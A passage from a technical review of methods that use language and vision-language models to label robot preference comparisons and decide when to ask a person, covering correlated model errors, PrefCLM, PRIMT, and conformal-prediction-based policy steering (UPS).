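| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 18,900 | 74% | 81.8% | 95.2% |
| DTD (textures) | 2,800 | 52% | 81.3% | 91.0% |

On five of the six datasets, a person has to label more than half of the images, though Li and colleagues describe the human effort as minimal. The human labels almost certainly came from the datasets' own answer keys, not from a person. The evidence is that the last column follows exactly from the two before it if every human label is right, and that the six datasets together would have needed about 148,000 human labels.

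Disagreement is a good way to find errors. If a person reviewed the same number of CIFAR-100 images chosen at random and CLIP labeled the rest, about 10.7% of the final labels would be wrong, compared with 3.1% when the images are chosen by disagreement. On the textures, the same calculation with Qwen, the better of the two models there, gives 20.8% for random choice and 9.0% for disagreement.

### Training on both kinds of label

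Some accepted labels are wrong, so Li and colleagues don't train on them as if they were certain. Write $\mathcal{L}(f(x), i)$ for the loss of classifier $f$ on image $x$ if the true category is $i$. Their estimator of the total loss, or risk, has one part for disputed images and one for agreed images:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{disputed}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agreed}}\Big[\sum_i P(y = i \mid Y, x)\, \mathcal{L}(f(x), i)\Big]$$

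For a disputed image, the loss uses the human label. For an image on which both models chose $Y$, the loss is averaged over all categories, each weighted by the probability that it is the true one given that choice. The estimator is "risk-consistent", meaning its expected value equals the expected loss on true labels, only if the person is always right and these probabilities are correct.

By default, the probabilities come from CLIP alone. The program multiplies CLIP's similarity scores by 100 and converts them to probabilities, so scores of 0.25 for "gramophone" and 0.24 for "accordion" become 73% and 27% if all other categories score much lower. Qwen's agreement determines which images enter this group but doesn't change the probabilities. If CLIP assigns a high probability to the wrong category and Qwen agrees, the classifier learns that category.

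Another problem with the printed training formula is that it gives the two groups equal weight whatever their size, because it averages the loss over each group separately and adds the averages. On EuroSAT, an agreed image would count 2.8 times as much as one with a human label. Dividing both sums by the total number of images would fix this.

On five datasets, the classifier, a single trainable layer on top of a frozen CLIP, still came within 1.3 percentage points of one trained on all the true labels. On the textures it reached 70.8%, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on true labels. Li and colleagues also tried discarding the agreed images and training only on the human labels. Accuracy on Caltech-101 fell from 94.7% to 57.5%, but on EuroSAT it stayed at about 95.5%, so the accepted labels added almost nothing there.

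### Errors that both models make

The main weakness of acceptance by agreement is that nobody reviews an error that both models make. Suppose two models label 1,000 robot comparisons with two possible answers, and each gets 200 wrong. How many errors get through depends on how far the two sets of 200 overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models judging true-or-false claims. With error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the errors,

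$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

which is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$ when both error rates are 20%.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong, accepted | Disputed, sent to a person | Error rate among accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 | 320 | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 240 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 160 | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 184 | 32 | 19.0% |
| 1 (identical) | 200 | 0 | 20.0% |

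As the correlation rises, the scheme gets worse, but the person has fewer pairs to review. At a correlation of 0.9, the person sees only 32 pairs, the same number of disputes that two independent models would produce if each were wrong about 1.6% of the time. Someone watching that number might therefore conclude that the models had become very accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available language models on text claims and found average correlations of about 0.25 to 0.4, depending on how they read out the models' verdicts. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, disagreement between the two models in a pair exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

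This problem is smaller in image classification, because two models that are both wrong usually name different categories. Li and colleagues' figures imply that both models were wrong on about 30% of the textures but chose the same wrong texture on only 9%, so the other 21% went to the person. If there had been only two possible answers, two wrong models would always have agreed, and all 30% would have passed unreviewed. For EuroSAT, the figures imply that both models were wrong on 39% of the images and chose the same wrong category on 5%.

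Adding a third model doesn't automatically help. Li and colleagues tried one with a looser rule, under which a person labels an image only if all three models give different labels. Accuracy on Caltech-101 fell from 94.7% to 74.2%. For a robot comparison with two possible answers, this rule would never send a pair to a person, since at least two of the three models must agree. A program could instead accept an answer only when all three models agree, but then more pairs would go to the person. Three independent models that are each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong on 0.8% of pairs and would disagree on 48%, which the person would have to judge.

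### What robot comparisons would require

The models would first have to be fairly accurate. *Robometer* reported that GPT-5-mini was right 55.5% of the time on unfamiliar robot videos. Two models with that accuracy would agree on about half of all pairs, even if their errors were independent, and only 61% of the agreed labels would be correct. At 80% accuracy, 94% of the agreed labels would be correct.

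The models would also have to make mistakes on different pairs, which is doubtful when they see the same frames and read the same instructions. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 image questions on which three separately trained VLMs gave the same confident wrong answer. That is a tiny sample, but Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) also found a systematic bias when they asked 13 models in *FailBench* whether robots had completed their tasks. The models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. Some of this bias would cancel out in a comparison, where it raises the ratings of both segments. It would not cancel out if one segment shows a clear failure to grip and the other shows an unclear failure that looks like success.

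Robotics researchers already use agreement in this way. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three VLMs rate robot episodes, kept the two that agreed most, and used their consensus to measure success. Selecting VLMs by agreement favors accurate ones, but it equally favors ones that make the same mistakes. The study did check its main trend against measures that don't use VLMs.

Checking models for contradictions is a partial safeguard that needs no human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, and count the cases where both models accept both. For robots, a program could show each pair of clips twice, swapping their order the second time. If a model picks the first clip both times, its answers contradict each other, and the pair can go to a person. This would catch a shared preference for whichever clip comes first, but not a shared preference for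 the worse movement, because the models would choose that movement in either order.

Finally, the person would have to judge the disputed pairs correctly, which is a safer assumption when labeling photographs of gramophones than when comparing two similar robot movements.

### PrefCLM: models that write the scoring rules

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters) lets people correct the criteria behind the labels. Without seeing the robot, each language model receives a written task description and an outline of the simulator's variables, such as joint angles and gripper position. It then writes a short Python program that scores a whole trajectory, a recorded run of states and actions. The standard setup has ten such programs, all from GPT-4o. One version keeps only the programs that agree well enough with 15 example comparisons from an expert.

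The programs differ even when they come from the same model. In the *PrefCLM* appendix, one program for a walking robot subtracts 100 points for a fall, which it defines as ending the clip too low. Another has no such penalty and bases 30% of the score on stability and 30% on speed. Some programs also contain mistakes. One for pressing a button counts the task as complete only if the gripper's position exactly equals the button's, which will almost never happen with decimal coordinates.

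To label a comparison, PrefCLM runs every program on both segments and combines the results with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for pooling uncertain evidence. Each program's scores become a belief with three parts: the first segment is better ($A$), the second is better ($B$), or undecided ($U$). Two beliefs $m_1$ and $m_2$ then combine as

$$m(A) = \frac{m_1(A)\,m_2(A) + m_1(A)\,m_2(U) + m_1(U)\,m_2(A)}{1 - K}$$

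where $K = m_1(A)\,m_2(B) + m_1(B)\,m_2(A)$ is the amount of conflict between them. The same formula with the letters exchanged gives $m(B)$, and further programs join one at a time.

For example, suppose one program assigns 0.6 to the first segment ($A$), 0.1 to the second ($B$) and 0.3 to undecided, while two others each assign 0.3 to $A$, 0.4 to $B$ and 0.3 to undecided. A majority vote picks $B$ by two to one. The fused belief is 0.60 for $A$ and 0.34 for $B$, because the one strong preference for $A$ outweighs the two weak preferences for $B$.

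In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' tests with ten GPT-4 programs, fusion beat voting, although the number of programs mattered at least as much.

| Method | Button pressing, final success | Walking, final score |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 38% | 479 |
| Ten programs, majority vote | 58% | 760 |
| Ten programs, fused | 75% | 847 |

The formula assumes that the sources are independent, but ten programs from one model are not independent. If all ten slightly favor the wrong segment, with a belief of 0.4 in the worse one and 0.3 in the better one, the fused belief in the worse segment is 82%. Shared errors therefore remain here too, and the fused belief in them is higher than any single program's. Mixing GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 did not clearly help. The mixed group did slightly better than three GPT-4 programs on the button task (41% against 37%) but worse on the walking task (642 against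 719).

### The user study

Users give PrefCLM feedback through comments. A user watching the robot might object that the spoon comes too directly towards the mouth. Each language model then revises its own program, perhaps by giving smoothness more weight or adding a measure of the path's curvature. The revised programs relabel old and new segments, and the reward model trains again on the new labels.

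Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that brings a spoon to a seated person's mouth. Ten people from one university took part, three women and seven men, with an average age of 24.5. The arm started with a policy trained in simulation to reach the mouth. Each participant said how the robot should behave, and the programs written from that description guided about two hours of further training. The participant then tried the robot and commented on it three times, with about two more hours of training after each round. Each method therefore took about eight hours of training per person.

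At the end, the participants tried each of three policies three times, in random order and without knowing which was which. One policy came from PrefCLM, one was the original, and one came from PrefEVO, which also used the participants' comments but relied on a single language model. Participants rated their satisfaction with each policy from 1 to 5, and also rated PrefCLM and PrefEVO for personalization. PrefCLM scored significantly higher than PrefEVO on both measures (p < 0.01), and both methods scored higher than the original policy on satisfaction.

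This is better evidence about real users than PrefVLM or ROVED offers, but it doesn't show how much the comments contributed. The original policy had no comments, but it also had eight hours less training. PrefEVO had comments too, so its lower ratings support using several programs. The study didn't test a version of PrefCLM that used only the participants' opening descriptions, which would have isolated the effect of the later comments. In a separate test on simulated tasks, two rounds of human feedback improved both methods.

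### Correcting a label or a criterion

Correcting a label in Li and colleagues' scheme fixes one item, while a comment in PrefCLM can change thousands of labels, since the drawer task alone uses 5,000 comparisons and the new programs rescore the stored ones. Each minute of human time can therefore improve many more labels, but a misunderstood comment can spoil just as many, and nobody checks them individually. The programs can also measure only what the simulator records, so they can't account for a user's complaint about motor noise if sound isn't among the recorded variables.

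In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues combine the two kinds of feedback. People choose between videos of trained robots, and a language model uses those choices to rewrite the reward functions. Because people give only comparisons, the model must infer the criterion behind each choice.

PrefCLM collects users' comments on a schedule, whether or not its programs agree, so it has no routing signal. This gives it one advantage over Li and colleagues' scheme, which accepts labels by agreement and shows a person only the disputed images. PrefCLM's users see what the robot has learned to do, so they can object to a spoon that moves too fast even if all ten programs rate it highly.

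## PRIMT: confidence from repeated votes, without a human

PrefCLM collects people's comments without estimating which labels are doubtful. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same group, computes a confidence for every label but never queries a person. When the models can't decide, it labels the pair −1, for "indecision". The training loss has no term for that label, so the pair is in effect discarded.

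### Text and keyframes

PRIMT uses PEBBLE's training loop with segments of 100 steps. A language model receives both segments as text listing numbers such as the gripper's position and the object's coordinates, while a VLM receives keyframes. A program picks frames where the robot pauses, where its motion changes abruptly and where the task moves from one phase to the next, then adds the first and last frames. On Meta-World this yields 10 to 20 frames per trajectory. In the experiments, both the language model and the VLM are GPT-4o.

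Examples from a door-opening task show why Wang and colleagues wanted both a VLM and a language model. In one pair, neither robot opens the door and the final frames look alike. The VLM could not choose, while the language model preferred the robot that had moved steadily towards the handle. In another pair, only one robot opens the door. This is obvious in the images, but the language model, judging from coordinates, rated both attempts successful.

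### Votes and confidence

Each source answers the same question $K$ times, with the order of the two segments shuffled. Every answer contains an analysis, a label (first better, second better or undecided) and a stated confidence between 0 and 1. The most frequent label wins. Its confidence is

$$C = \alpha\,\bar{C} + (1-\alpha)\,\dot{C}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average stated confidence of the votes for the winning label, $\dot{C}$ is the share of all votes that it received, and $\alpha$ is typically 0.5. If four of five votes agree and their average stated confidence is 0.9, then $C = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.85$.

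The losing votes count only by their number. The score is 0.85 whether the dissenting vote came with a confidence of 0.1 or 1.0.

Mixing the two quantities is sensible because stated confidence alone is often unreliable. *VL-Calibration* (2026) measured an average gap of 42 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in Qwen3-VL models, and special training cut the gap to about 10. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), two small models' stated confidence ranked their errors no better than chance, although the probabilities they assigned to their own output tokens ranked the errors almost perfectly in the best case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier work that better prompts don't reliably fix overconfidence, but combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

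If a model states a confidence of 0.9 almost every time, the ranking depends entirely on the vote share. The number of votes, $K$, then matters a lot, but Wang and colleagues don't report it. With three votes, for example, the share can only distinguish a unanimous result from a split one.

Repeated votes also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. If GPT-4o picks the worse segment of some pair 80% of the time, the majority of five independent votes will be wrong 94% of the time, often with a high score.

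### What shuffling the order catches

The shuffling lets PRIMT detect one kind of consistent mistake, a preference for a position. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), a VLM called LLaVA chose which of two images matched a caption. It was right about 95% of the time on one set of captions and under 1% on the other, apparently because it nearly always chose the first image. Repeated votes in a fixed order would have been almost unanimous. Order affects newer models too. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), swapping two images in a question about camera movement should have reversed GPT-5's answer, but did so only 59.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

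Averaging answers over different orders is an established remedy for position bias. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of audio models, notes that it consistently reduces this bias in multiple-choice questions but requires more computation.

Even with random shuffling, a model that always chooses the first segment can get high confidence scores. If the program randomizes the order for each of five votes, all five have the same order in 6.25% of cases, and at least four do in 37.5%. With a stated confidence of 0.9, more than a third of this model's meaningless labels would score 0.85 or higher. Showing the pair equally often in each order would prevent this, because the model's votes would always tie.

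The best evidence on robot data comes from a simpler version of the check. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced RL-SaLLM-F, in which GPT-4o-mini compares two trajectories written as text, once in each order. The program keeps the label if the two answers agree and otherwise discards the pair.

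| Task | Label accuracy without the check | Label accuracy with the check | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 63.1% | 72.3% | 36.7% |
| Open a door | 60.1% | 65.2% | 37.9% |
| Unlock a door | 66.3% | 71.7% | 34.1% |
| Pull a handle | 61.1% | 67.7% | 37.4% |

The check adds 5 to 9 percentage points and costs more than a third of the pairs. On the button task, two independent answers that were each right 63.1% of the time would have disagreed on 47% of pairs, and 74% of the remaining labels would have been right. The model disagreed with itself less often than that and ended up slightly less accurate, which suggests that some of its errors survive the swap. (The columns come from separate training runs, so the pairs were not identical.)

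Tu and colleagues also tried keeping the contradictory pairs and labeling them as ties. That harmed the reward model, and discarding them worked better.

### Combining the two sources

PRIMT next combines the two labels into one using probabilistic soft logic, a method in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and weighted rules push the result towards one label or another. PRIMT uses four rules.

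- If both sources give the same label and at least one is confident, use that label.
- If they conflict, favor the VLM to the extent that it is confident and the two sets of keyframes look different.
- If they conflict, favor the language model to the extent that it is confident and one motion is jerkier than the other.
- If neither source is confident, choose indecision.

The program calculates how strongly a rule with two conditions applies by adding the conditions' degrees of truth and subtracting 1, with a minimum of 0. For example, the VLM might prefer the first segment with confidence 0.85 and a visual difference of 0.70, while the language model prefers the second with confidence 0.75 and a difference in motion of 0.60.

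| Rule | Strength | Label it favors |
|---|---|---|
| VLM confident, keyframes differ | 0.85 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.55 | First segment better |
| Language model confident, motions differ | 0.75 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.35 | Second segment better |
| Neither source confident | 0.15 + 0.25 − 1 is negative, so 0 | Indecision |

With equal rule weights, the first segment wins. (The appendix of the PRIMT paper subtracts one too many in its own worked rule, which would stop the rule from ever having an effect. This is probably a misprint.)

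The indecision rule is weak. Its strength is $1 - C_{\text{VLM}} - C_{\text{LLM}}$, so it has no effect unless the two confidences add up to less than 1. Even if each source's winning label gets only three votes out of five, the stated confidences would have to average below 0.4 for the rule to apply, and overconfident models will rarely state confidences that low. If the code follows the paper, most of PRIMT's undecided labels must therefore come from the models voting "undecided", much as in RL-VLM-F, rather than from the confidence score.

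### Results against a scripted teacher

Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT on eight simulated tasks, with five random seeds per task. A robot stands or walks in two of the tasks, and an arm handles objects in the other six. GPT-4o supplied up to 20,000 labels per run. The comparison methods included RL-VLM-F, RL-SaLLM-F, PrefCLM, and PEBBLE with a scripted teacher.

PRIMT learned faster and reached higher final performance than the other methods that use language or vision-language models. Its average final performance was within 1% to 3% of the scripted teacher's, and it beat the scripted teacher at sweeping an object into a target area and inserting a peg into the side of a box. On an additional two-armed peg task, its final success rate was 64%, compared with 78% for the scripted teacher and 33% for RL-VLM-F.

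The paper also compares PRIMT's labels with the scripted teacher's and sorts them into correct, wrong and undecided. It shows the shares as bar charts and gives no percentages in the text. Wang and colleagues report that PRIMT had more correct labels and fewer undecided ones than RL-VLM-F. They also report that it had more correct labels than versions of PRIMT without voting or without the combining rules.

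Label quality cannot explain the two wins over the scripted teacher, because by this measure the scripted teacher's labels are all correct. But PRIMT had two additions that the scripted-teacher runs lacked. Before training, a language model writes code that produces 200 plausible attempts at the task. During training, it also makes segments that won a comparison slightly worse, for example by adding a hesitation before the grasp, and an extra loss teaches the reward model that the changed steps caused the difference.

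Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT with parts removed, which gives some idea of what each contributes. Without the initial attempts, the robot learned more slowly but finished at about the same level. Final performance dropped significantly without the altered segments or without the extra loss. It dropped especially severely without the combining rules, so label quality matters too. But these tests covered opening a door and picking up an object, not the two tasks where PRIMT beat the scripted teacher. Wang and colleagues also didn't give the synthesized trajectories to the scripted teacher, which would have shown directly how much those trajectories contributed to the result. The altered segments are the most likely cause of the wins. Another possibility is that the benchmark's reward is an imperfect measure of success, as Tu and colleagues suspected when their own method beat a scripted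 teacher on some tasks.

Undecided labels were more common without the initial attempts, so PRIMT's lower rate of undecided labels is partly due to easier questions.

### Did anyone test the confidence score?

Wang and colleagues never compare the confidence score with label accuracy, so neither its calibration nor its error ranking is known.

The closest experiment concerns the other half of the conflict rules. A human expert labeled 200 pairs from the button task, and Wang and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much their keyframes differed and how much their motions differed. The VLM was generally more accurate when the keyframes differed more, and the language model was generally more accurate when the motions differed more, which supports using those two measures.

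An indirect test is less favorable to the score. The version without combining rules, which did so badly, took the label from whichever source had the higher confidence, so confidence was evidently a poor way to choose between the two sources. It might still rank errors well within each source, since confidence scores from different models are hard to compare if one always states 0.95 and the other always states 0.8. The version without voting also did worse, but that result shows the benefit of majority labels and doesn't test the score separately.

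### Indecision as a reason to ask a person

PRIMT could easily send its undecided pairs to a person instead of discarding them. The program already identifies them, and nobody would need to set a threshold. But a yes-or-no label can't rank the pairs. If a run produced 3,000 of them and the label budget allowed 500, the program would need another way to choose which ones to send.

Asking a person about many of these pairs may also waste their time. Tu and colleagues describe two failed attempts at pressing a button, one drifting upward and the other to the left and back, and note that people would struggle to say which is better. Undecided labels also don't flag errors the model makes confidently. Li and colleagues give the example of two soccer images in which the ball is barely visible. A model that fails to detect the ball might choose the same wrong image in every vote because of a more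 prominent feature.

Pairs that get different labels from the text and the keyframes look more promising to defer. PRIMT resolves these conflicts by rule, but in the door example, where one robot succeeds and the other fails, a person could choose the right label at a glance. Deferring such pairs would resemble Human-Corrected Labels and would also miss errors that both sources share. No experiment has tried either kind of deferral with PRIMT.

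### The case for leaving people out

PRIMT's results support a simpler policy of improving the automatic labels and discarding the doubtful ones without asking a human. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues estimate that 10,000 human comparisons take about 84 hours, or 30 seconds each. The paper estimates that 20,000 human labels would cost \$1,000 to \$2,000 per task, while PRIMT's model queries cost \$80 to \$124.

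A robot can learn from labels even when many of them are wrong. RL-SaLLM-F matched or beat a scripted teacher on several Meta-World tasks although about 30% of its labels were wrong, helped by imagined trajectories that the language model wrote as better examples. It did much worse on the harder tasks in the PRIMT experiments. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* replaced its VLM with a scripted teacher and flipped a fixed share of the answers at random. At every error rate tried, the robot learned to open a door faster than it did without labels. However, the labels in that method only supplement a true reward for finishing the task, whereas PRIMT's reward model learns only from labels.

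The cost comparison is also with a run in which people label everything. A hybrid might ask them about 1,000 pairs, which at the paper's rates would add \$50 to \$100 and about eight hours of work. The PRIMT experiments don't measure how much those labels would improve the robot, so we can't tell whether they would be worth the money. It is also unclear why PRIMT cost only 43% more than RL-VLM-F on Meta-World, since both used the same keyframes and prompt. Asking the VLM about each pair even twice should have doubled the bill, unless PRIMT labeled fewer pairs or paid less for repeated prompts.

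All of these tasks also have a goal that fits in one sentence and a simulator can check. The case for leaving people out is weaker when the goal depends on one person's preferences, as in PrefCLM's feeding study.

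## Uncertainty-aware policy steering: calibrated requests for human help

PRIMT discards the pairs that its models cannot decide. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026, Carnegie Mellon University) describes uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), which instead uses a VLM's uncertainty to determine when a robot needs human help during a task. The VLM evaluates several movements the robot could make next. The robot then makes one of them, asks the user a question, or asks the user to take over the controls.

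UPS defers to humans during deployment, rather than to label data for a reward model. The VLM's judgment selects the robot's next movement, and the user's answer settles the current task. UPS matters for comparisons because its threshold for asking has a statistical guarantee, which PrefVLM, ROVED and PRIMT don't have.

The method comes from KnowNo, introduced by Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In KnowNo, a language model lists possible next steps for a robot and gives each a probability. If the user says to put the bowl in the microwave and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, several steps may look plausible, so the robot asks for help. KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever step it chooses. In trials in an office kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed the task only 76% of the time. UPS addresses this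 gap by having the VLM choose among movements that the robot's policy proposes.

### From movements to a multiple-choice question

UPS goes through the following steps in each phase of a task, such as grasping a cup or placing it.

1. The policy, which learned by imitating human demonstrations, proposes ten movements.
2. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images from the robot's actions, predicts the outcome of each movement.
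3. A VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. The program merges descriptions that mean the same thing.
4. Another VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives the user's instruction and the descriptions as a multiple-choice question. The program adds "none of the above", and the VLM gives every option a probability.
5. The program keeps each option whose probability reaches a threshold.

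Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with three requests to a robot that can put a block in either of two holes at the back of a table. The last row assumes a threshold of 0.35.

| Option | "Back left corner" | "My dominant-hand side" | "Front left hole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot fails to insert the block | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The block goes in the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| The block goes in the back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
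| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| Response | Makes the movement | Asks "left or right?" | Requests a physical correction |

When the user answers a question, the VLM rewrites the instruction and judges the options again. When only "none of the above" remains, the user steers the arm with a controller. These corrections train a small network that adjusts the policy's movements in later tasks.

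### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the threshold. Given calibration cases with known answers and a target rate, it returns a threshold at which the options kept will include the right answer at least that often. Yuan and colleagues used 80 calibration cases per task and a target of 85%. When each case has one correct option, the procedure is as follows.

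1. A person marks the correct option in each of the 80 cases.
2. The program scores each case as one minus the probability that the VLM gave to the correct option. If the VLM gave it 0.83, the score is 0.17. A high score means that the VLM thought the right answer unlikely.
3. The program sorts the 80 scores from lowest to highest.
4. It takes the score at position $\lceil (80+1) \times 0.85 \rceil = \lceil 68.85 \rceil = 69$ and calls it $\hat{q}$.
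5. In a new case, it keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

If the 69th score is 0.65, the threshold is 0.35, as in the table above.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 80 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 69th calibration score is therefore at least 69/81, or 85.2%, and whenever that happens, the right option passes the threshold. Formally, the guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability distribution.

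The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated VLM because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model's probabilities. Poor calibration does lead to more questions, though. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen task, GPT-3.5 favored the last options on the list regardless of content. KnowNo still met its 85% target, but the share of cases in which it needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

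The 85% is an average over all possible calibration sets. With 80 cases, the true rate varies around the target with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points and falls below 75% for roughly one set in 100. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. With 80 cases, the same assurance would require the 76th score instead of the 69th, and the robot would ask for help more often. Yuan and colleagues also invoke this stronger guarantee, but their formula gives the 69th score.

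### One score for the whole task

The phases of a robot's task depend on each other. If the robot grasps a cup by its edge, the images and options in the placing phase will differ from those after a clean grasp. The phases of one task therefore aren't independent samples from the same distribution.

KnowNo and UPS solve this by treating a complete task as one case and scoring it by its worst moment. In UPS, the score is

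$$\kappa = 1 - \min_{i}\; \min_{y \in Y_i} P(y \mid x_i)$$

where $i$ runs over the two or three phases, $x_i$ is what the VLM receives in phase $i$, and $Y_i$ contains all the correct options in that phase. Suppose the VLM gives 0.95 to the correct grasp, and then 0.42 and 0.39 to two bins that both fit the instruction. The score is $1 - 0.39 = 0.61$. If the least probable correct option passes the threshold, all the others do too, so the 85% applies to the task from start to finish.

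When several options are correct, KnowNo uses the most probable one, because a robot told to fetch a soda can bring either a Coke or a Sprite. UPS instead requires every correct option to pass, so that the user sees the full choice. This protects users who have a preference but haven't stated it, but it also means questioning users who don't care which bin the cup goes in.

Scoring by the worst moment can also make the sets of remaining options much larger, because one difficult step can determine the score of a whole task. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested a similar method on simulated robots that follow directions through buildings. When every step was treated as a separate case, the options kept for one navigation model included the correct move in 85% of steps, below the 90% target. Using one score per route and adjusting for the model's confidence at each step raised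 this to 97%, but the average number of options kept rose from 2.6 to 6.7.

### Listing what the user might mean

To get better probabilities before calibration, UPS has the VLM consider the user's possible intentions separately from the robot's options. The VLM lists the intentions $\theta$ that fit the instruction, gives each a probability, and then judges the options under each intention. The final probability of option $y$ is

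$$P(y) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

This helps most when the proposed movements cover only one of the things the user might want. Suppose all ten movements put the block in the right hole and the user has asked for the "dominant-hand side". A VLM that judges the options directly tends to favor the right hole heavily, because no listed movement uses the left one. Suppose it instead starts by assigning probability 0.6 to the user being right-handed and 0.4 to the user being left-handed. It then gives 0.95 to the matching option in each case, which is the right hole for a right-handed user and "none of the above" for a left-handed one, and 0.05 to the other option. The right hole gets $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$ and "none of the above" gets 0.41. Both pass a threshold of 0.35, so the robot asks the user.

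The result depends on the probability the VLM assigns to each intention. About 90% of people are right-handed, and a VLM that used this figure would assign "none of the above" a probability of only 0.14. The robot would then use the hole on the right without asking, which is wrong for every left-handed user.

### Questions and coverage in the experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS with a real robot arm on two tasks, putting a cup in one of two bins and a block in one of two holes. A third task, in simulation, was to put a square nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. Each task had 40 test cases, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones.

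The main measure is coverage, which in conformal prediction means the share of cases where the robot keeps every correct option. In the accept-or-defer rule described at the start, coverage meant the share of answers accepted without deferring to a person. A robot that kept every option would have perfect coverage, so Yuan and colleagues also measured how often the robot asked a question.

The paper compares three ways of getting probabilities from the VLM. Probabilities the VLM stated directly were poorly calibrated, which led to overconfidence or coverage far below the target. Having it reason step by step first often made it find ambiguity everywhere, with clarification rates of nearly 100% in some versions. Having it list the user's intentions gave the best balance, with at least 85% coverage and fewer questions when combined with conformal prediction.

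The VLM's stated probabilities also worked better than the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters (A, B, C, etc.), which were biased towards certain options. The two small VLMs mentioned in the discussion of PRIMT showed the opposite, so neither source of confidence is reliably better.

With 40 test cases, a measured coverage of 85% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the experiments can't distinguish 85% from 80% or 90%. The results for tasks the robot couldn't do are even less certain. The policy failed to propose a suitable placement in only five of the 20 clear test cases on the cup task, and in five in simulation. One case can change a rate based on five cases by up to 20 points.

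A later comparison suggests that performance depends on the confidence score as well as the conformal method. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), a robot had to identify the object a user meant and could ask a limited number of simulated questions. Two conformal methods that used a different uncertainty score did better than both KnowNo and a VLM's self-reported confidence at every question budget.

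### Success rates and human effort

Yuan and colleagues also measured how often the robot completed its task. Forewarn, an earlier system, has a VLM choose among the movements without calibration or questions.

| | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear | Block, ambiguous | Nut, clear | Nut, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% | 65% | 25% |
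| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| UPS after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 70% | 65% |

(For Forewarn on the ambiguous nut cases, the paper's chart shows 25% but its appendix lists 0%.)

Each percentage comes from 20 trials. On the two real tasks, UPS with questions beat Forewarn by 15 points in ambiguous cases, or three trials out of 20. Learning from physical corrections added another 15 points, making up the 30-point improvement reported in the paper's introduction. A more telling result is that Forewarn made a wrong movement in eight of the 20 trials with ambiguous instructions about the cup, while UPS with questions did so in two.

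These success rates show that asking helps, but they don't test the threshold, because Forewarn could not ask. A robot that asked about every instruction might have succeeded as often. The evidence for the threshold is that UPS kept its coverage while asking fewer questions than the other scoring methods.

Yuan and colleagues compared the human effort required by UPS with that required by two methods of correcting robots. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they see fit. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests a takeover when several versions of its policy differ on the next action. The intervention rate is the average share of a trajectory's steps that involve a person.

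| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

UPS has the lowest rate on all three tasks, though its lead over HG-DAgger on the block task is small. The measure favors UPS because it counts a question and its answer as a single step, which adds 0.01 in a trajectory of 100 steps, however long the user takes to read and reply. It also favors HG-DAgger because it ignores the time the person spends watching. UPS's advantage over both methods probably comes partly from choosing among ten proposed movements, which leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

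### What the 85% does and doesn't promise

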